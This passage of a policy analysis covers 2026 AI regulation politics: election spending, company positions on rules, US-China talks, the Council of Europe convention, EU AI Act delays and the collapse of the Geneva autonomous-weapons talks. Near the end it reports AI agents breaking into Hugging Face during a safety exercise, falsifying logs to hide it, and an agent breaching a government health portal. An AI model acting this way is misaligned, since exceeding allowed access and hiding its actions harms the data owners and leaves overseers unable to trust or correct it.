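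Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, though many of those 41 were in safe seats. Leading the Future also spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a June primary, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Supporters of regulation therefore had at least as much money as opponents in this election, which is unusual for the kind of rule that Wilson called entrepreneurial.

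### Why some companies ask for rules

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An employees' letter in July had a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

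A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together because each company could decide for itself. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own AI launch. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in November. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster. Wang called on researchers to depart from the "default path", but that does not necessarily mean he supports a law.

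Sincere concern probably explains part of the support for rules. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that lack similar constraints. This is weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice, because companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus. But it shows why a company with such measures would want its competitors to adopt them too.

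Anthropic's conduct in February fits this wish for equal rules. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The states in the ten-state example had the same reason not to stop alone. But a company that just wanted to carry on could also give that reason. If a company supported a specific limit that delayed its own next model, that would be better evidence that it wants equal rules than a general call for cooperation.

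Some rules would also protect the leading companies from cheaper rivals. Models that anyone can download are about four months behind closed models on average, and in August they handled more than half of the text passing through Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13 per cent in April. A ban on releasing powerful models openly would remove much of this competition, and tighter limits on chip exports would hold back the Chinese companies that make some of the downloadable models.

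California's 2025 AI law fits that explanation badly. Anthropic endorsed it, although the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Public First later helped the law's author, Scott Wiener, win a seat in Congress. Capture remains possible but unproven. A wish for equal rules explains more of Anthropic's behaviour than a wish to burden small rivals does, and wanting equal rules is compatible with sincere concern.

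OpenAI is harder to place because its leaders have taken conflicting positions. Reuters reported in September that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future earlier in the year. He dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many employees objected. AI companies depend on a small number of skilled people, so their employees may have more influence over such decisions than workers in a chemical plant or a cigarette factory.

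On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Companies that disagree about binding rules all signed it, so signing is weak evidence of what each would accept in law.

### The United States and China

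Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his government now calls "super intelligence". He also said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). The two positions are compatible if he means light rules agreed with China alone, but they leave little room for a treaty that halts frontier training.

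The American government treats its lead in AI as a matter of national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend the country against attacks using Chinese models. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy with a licence because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, export controls will restrain it less, and a treaty based on counting chips will depend more on inspections inside China.

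China speaks more favourably of international rules. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It has also worked hard on technical standards, which are usually voluntary. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, describes how a Chinese state-backed academy leads work on a system for testing AI models at the UN's telecommunications agency. Whoever writes such tests helps decide which models count as safe. On autonomous weapons, China has supported banning "unacceptable" ones, but it defines these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.

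China also has reason to avoid a limit that would preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA.

After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The channel could therefore lead to binding domestic rules, even though the arrangement itself imposes no limits. McGuire thought the September results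 might be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allowed.

On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. An unwritten agreement can bind states in principle, but neither government has indicated that it meant to accept a legal duty.

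Even as a political promise, the understanding is vague. Bessent's first phrase covers any military decision, but he also summed it up as a rule that no major operation should begin unless a human is involved. Under that rule, a commander could approve an operation and then let drones choose their own targets. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

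The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

### Two binding texts on AI

Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that such frameworks are hard to achieve because the governments and companies best able to control AI are the least willing to do so.

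Governments have nevertheless written one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* explains that members must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a remedy when AI violates their rights.

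These duties apply to public authorities and to companies working for them. Each government decides how far they apply to other private companies. A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Members report on what they have done, but the convention sets no penalty for doing nothing, and a member can withdraw by giving notice.

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Signing it in 2024 did not bind them to its duties. Even in force, it would barely restrict military AI or the training of frontier models, which helps explain why governments with strong AI industries could sign it.

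The European Union's AI Act goes much further, because it binds companies directly and backs its rules with large fines. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed those duties to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

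Industry pressure contributed to the delay, but so did late technical standards. Companies needed the standards to comply, so the original date would have been difficult to enforce. The law that set the delay also added bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European companies thus gained time to meet the expensive requirements, while the rules against a widely hated abuse became stricter. The companies did not get the act repealed, and a government that disliked it could not withdraw from it without leaving the EU.

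### How the Geneva talks ended

The talks on autonomous weapons came closer to a binding treaty than any talks on frontier AI. Before the November conference in Geneva, the governments of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a rule book (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants such a treaty, reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The United States wanted to allow five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

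Because the conference needed consensus, the majority had to keep making concessions. By Thursday evening the draft offered alternatives to both "negotiate" and "protocol". Supporters then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and by two on Saturday morning they had agreed not to state whether it would be binding. Russia still objected, and by half past three the draft no longer contained "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions".

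Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other governments could not tell whether this limit was real, as in Putnam's two-level game. Russia did most of the open blocking, but Løvold writes that the United States had also weakened the text, both at these talks and at an expert meeting in September. The final wording, adopted on 21 November, lets either country veto a binding result later.

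Armies also have more to lose from binding AI rules than they did from the ban on blinding lasers. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres to a target. A person may have chosen the target, so these drones are not necessarily fully autonomous, but they give armies a reason to keep developing the technology.

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. They could hold their own conference, as supporters of the mine ban did, or ask the UN General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. In December 2024, 166 states voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. But the resolution called for consultations, and some of its supporters might not accept a ban. A treaty made this way could set a clear standard, but Russia and the United States could stay out, and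 a member with a hostile neighbour might later leave, as Finland left the mine treaty.

### Incidents and voters

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These events made loss of control easier to picture than forecasts do. In response, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Triolo thought a similar break-in would likely prompt use of the new channel with China.

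Voters had also become more hostile to AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI funding groups had changed their tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties. Culpepper's work would predict this. But the elections do not show how many voters want an international treaty, because people who dislike AI may be thinking of electricity bills or jobs.

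Opponents of regulation still have an easier task in Congress. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a treaty needs 67 if every senator votes. But some candidates the group supported have since called for safeguards, so its spending may not secure their lasting support.

The incidents and the election have made domestic rules on testing and reporting more likely, especially since some large companies say they want them. The incidents and the election have had much less effect on international rules. The United States and China agreed to warn each other of accidents, but less than three weeks after the election, the United States helped keep a binding commitment out of the Geneva text.
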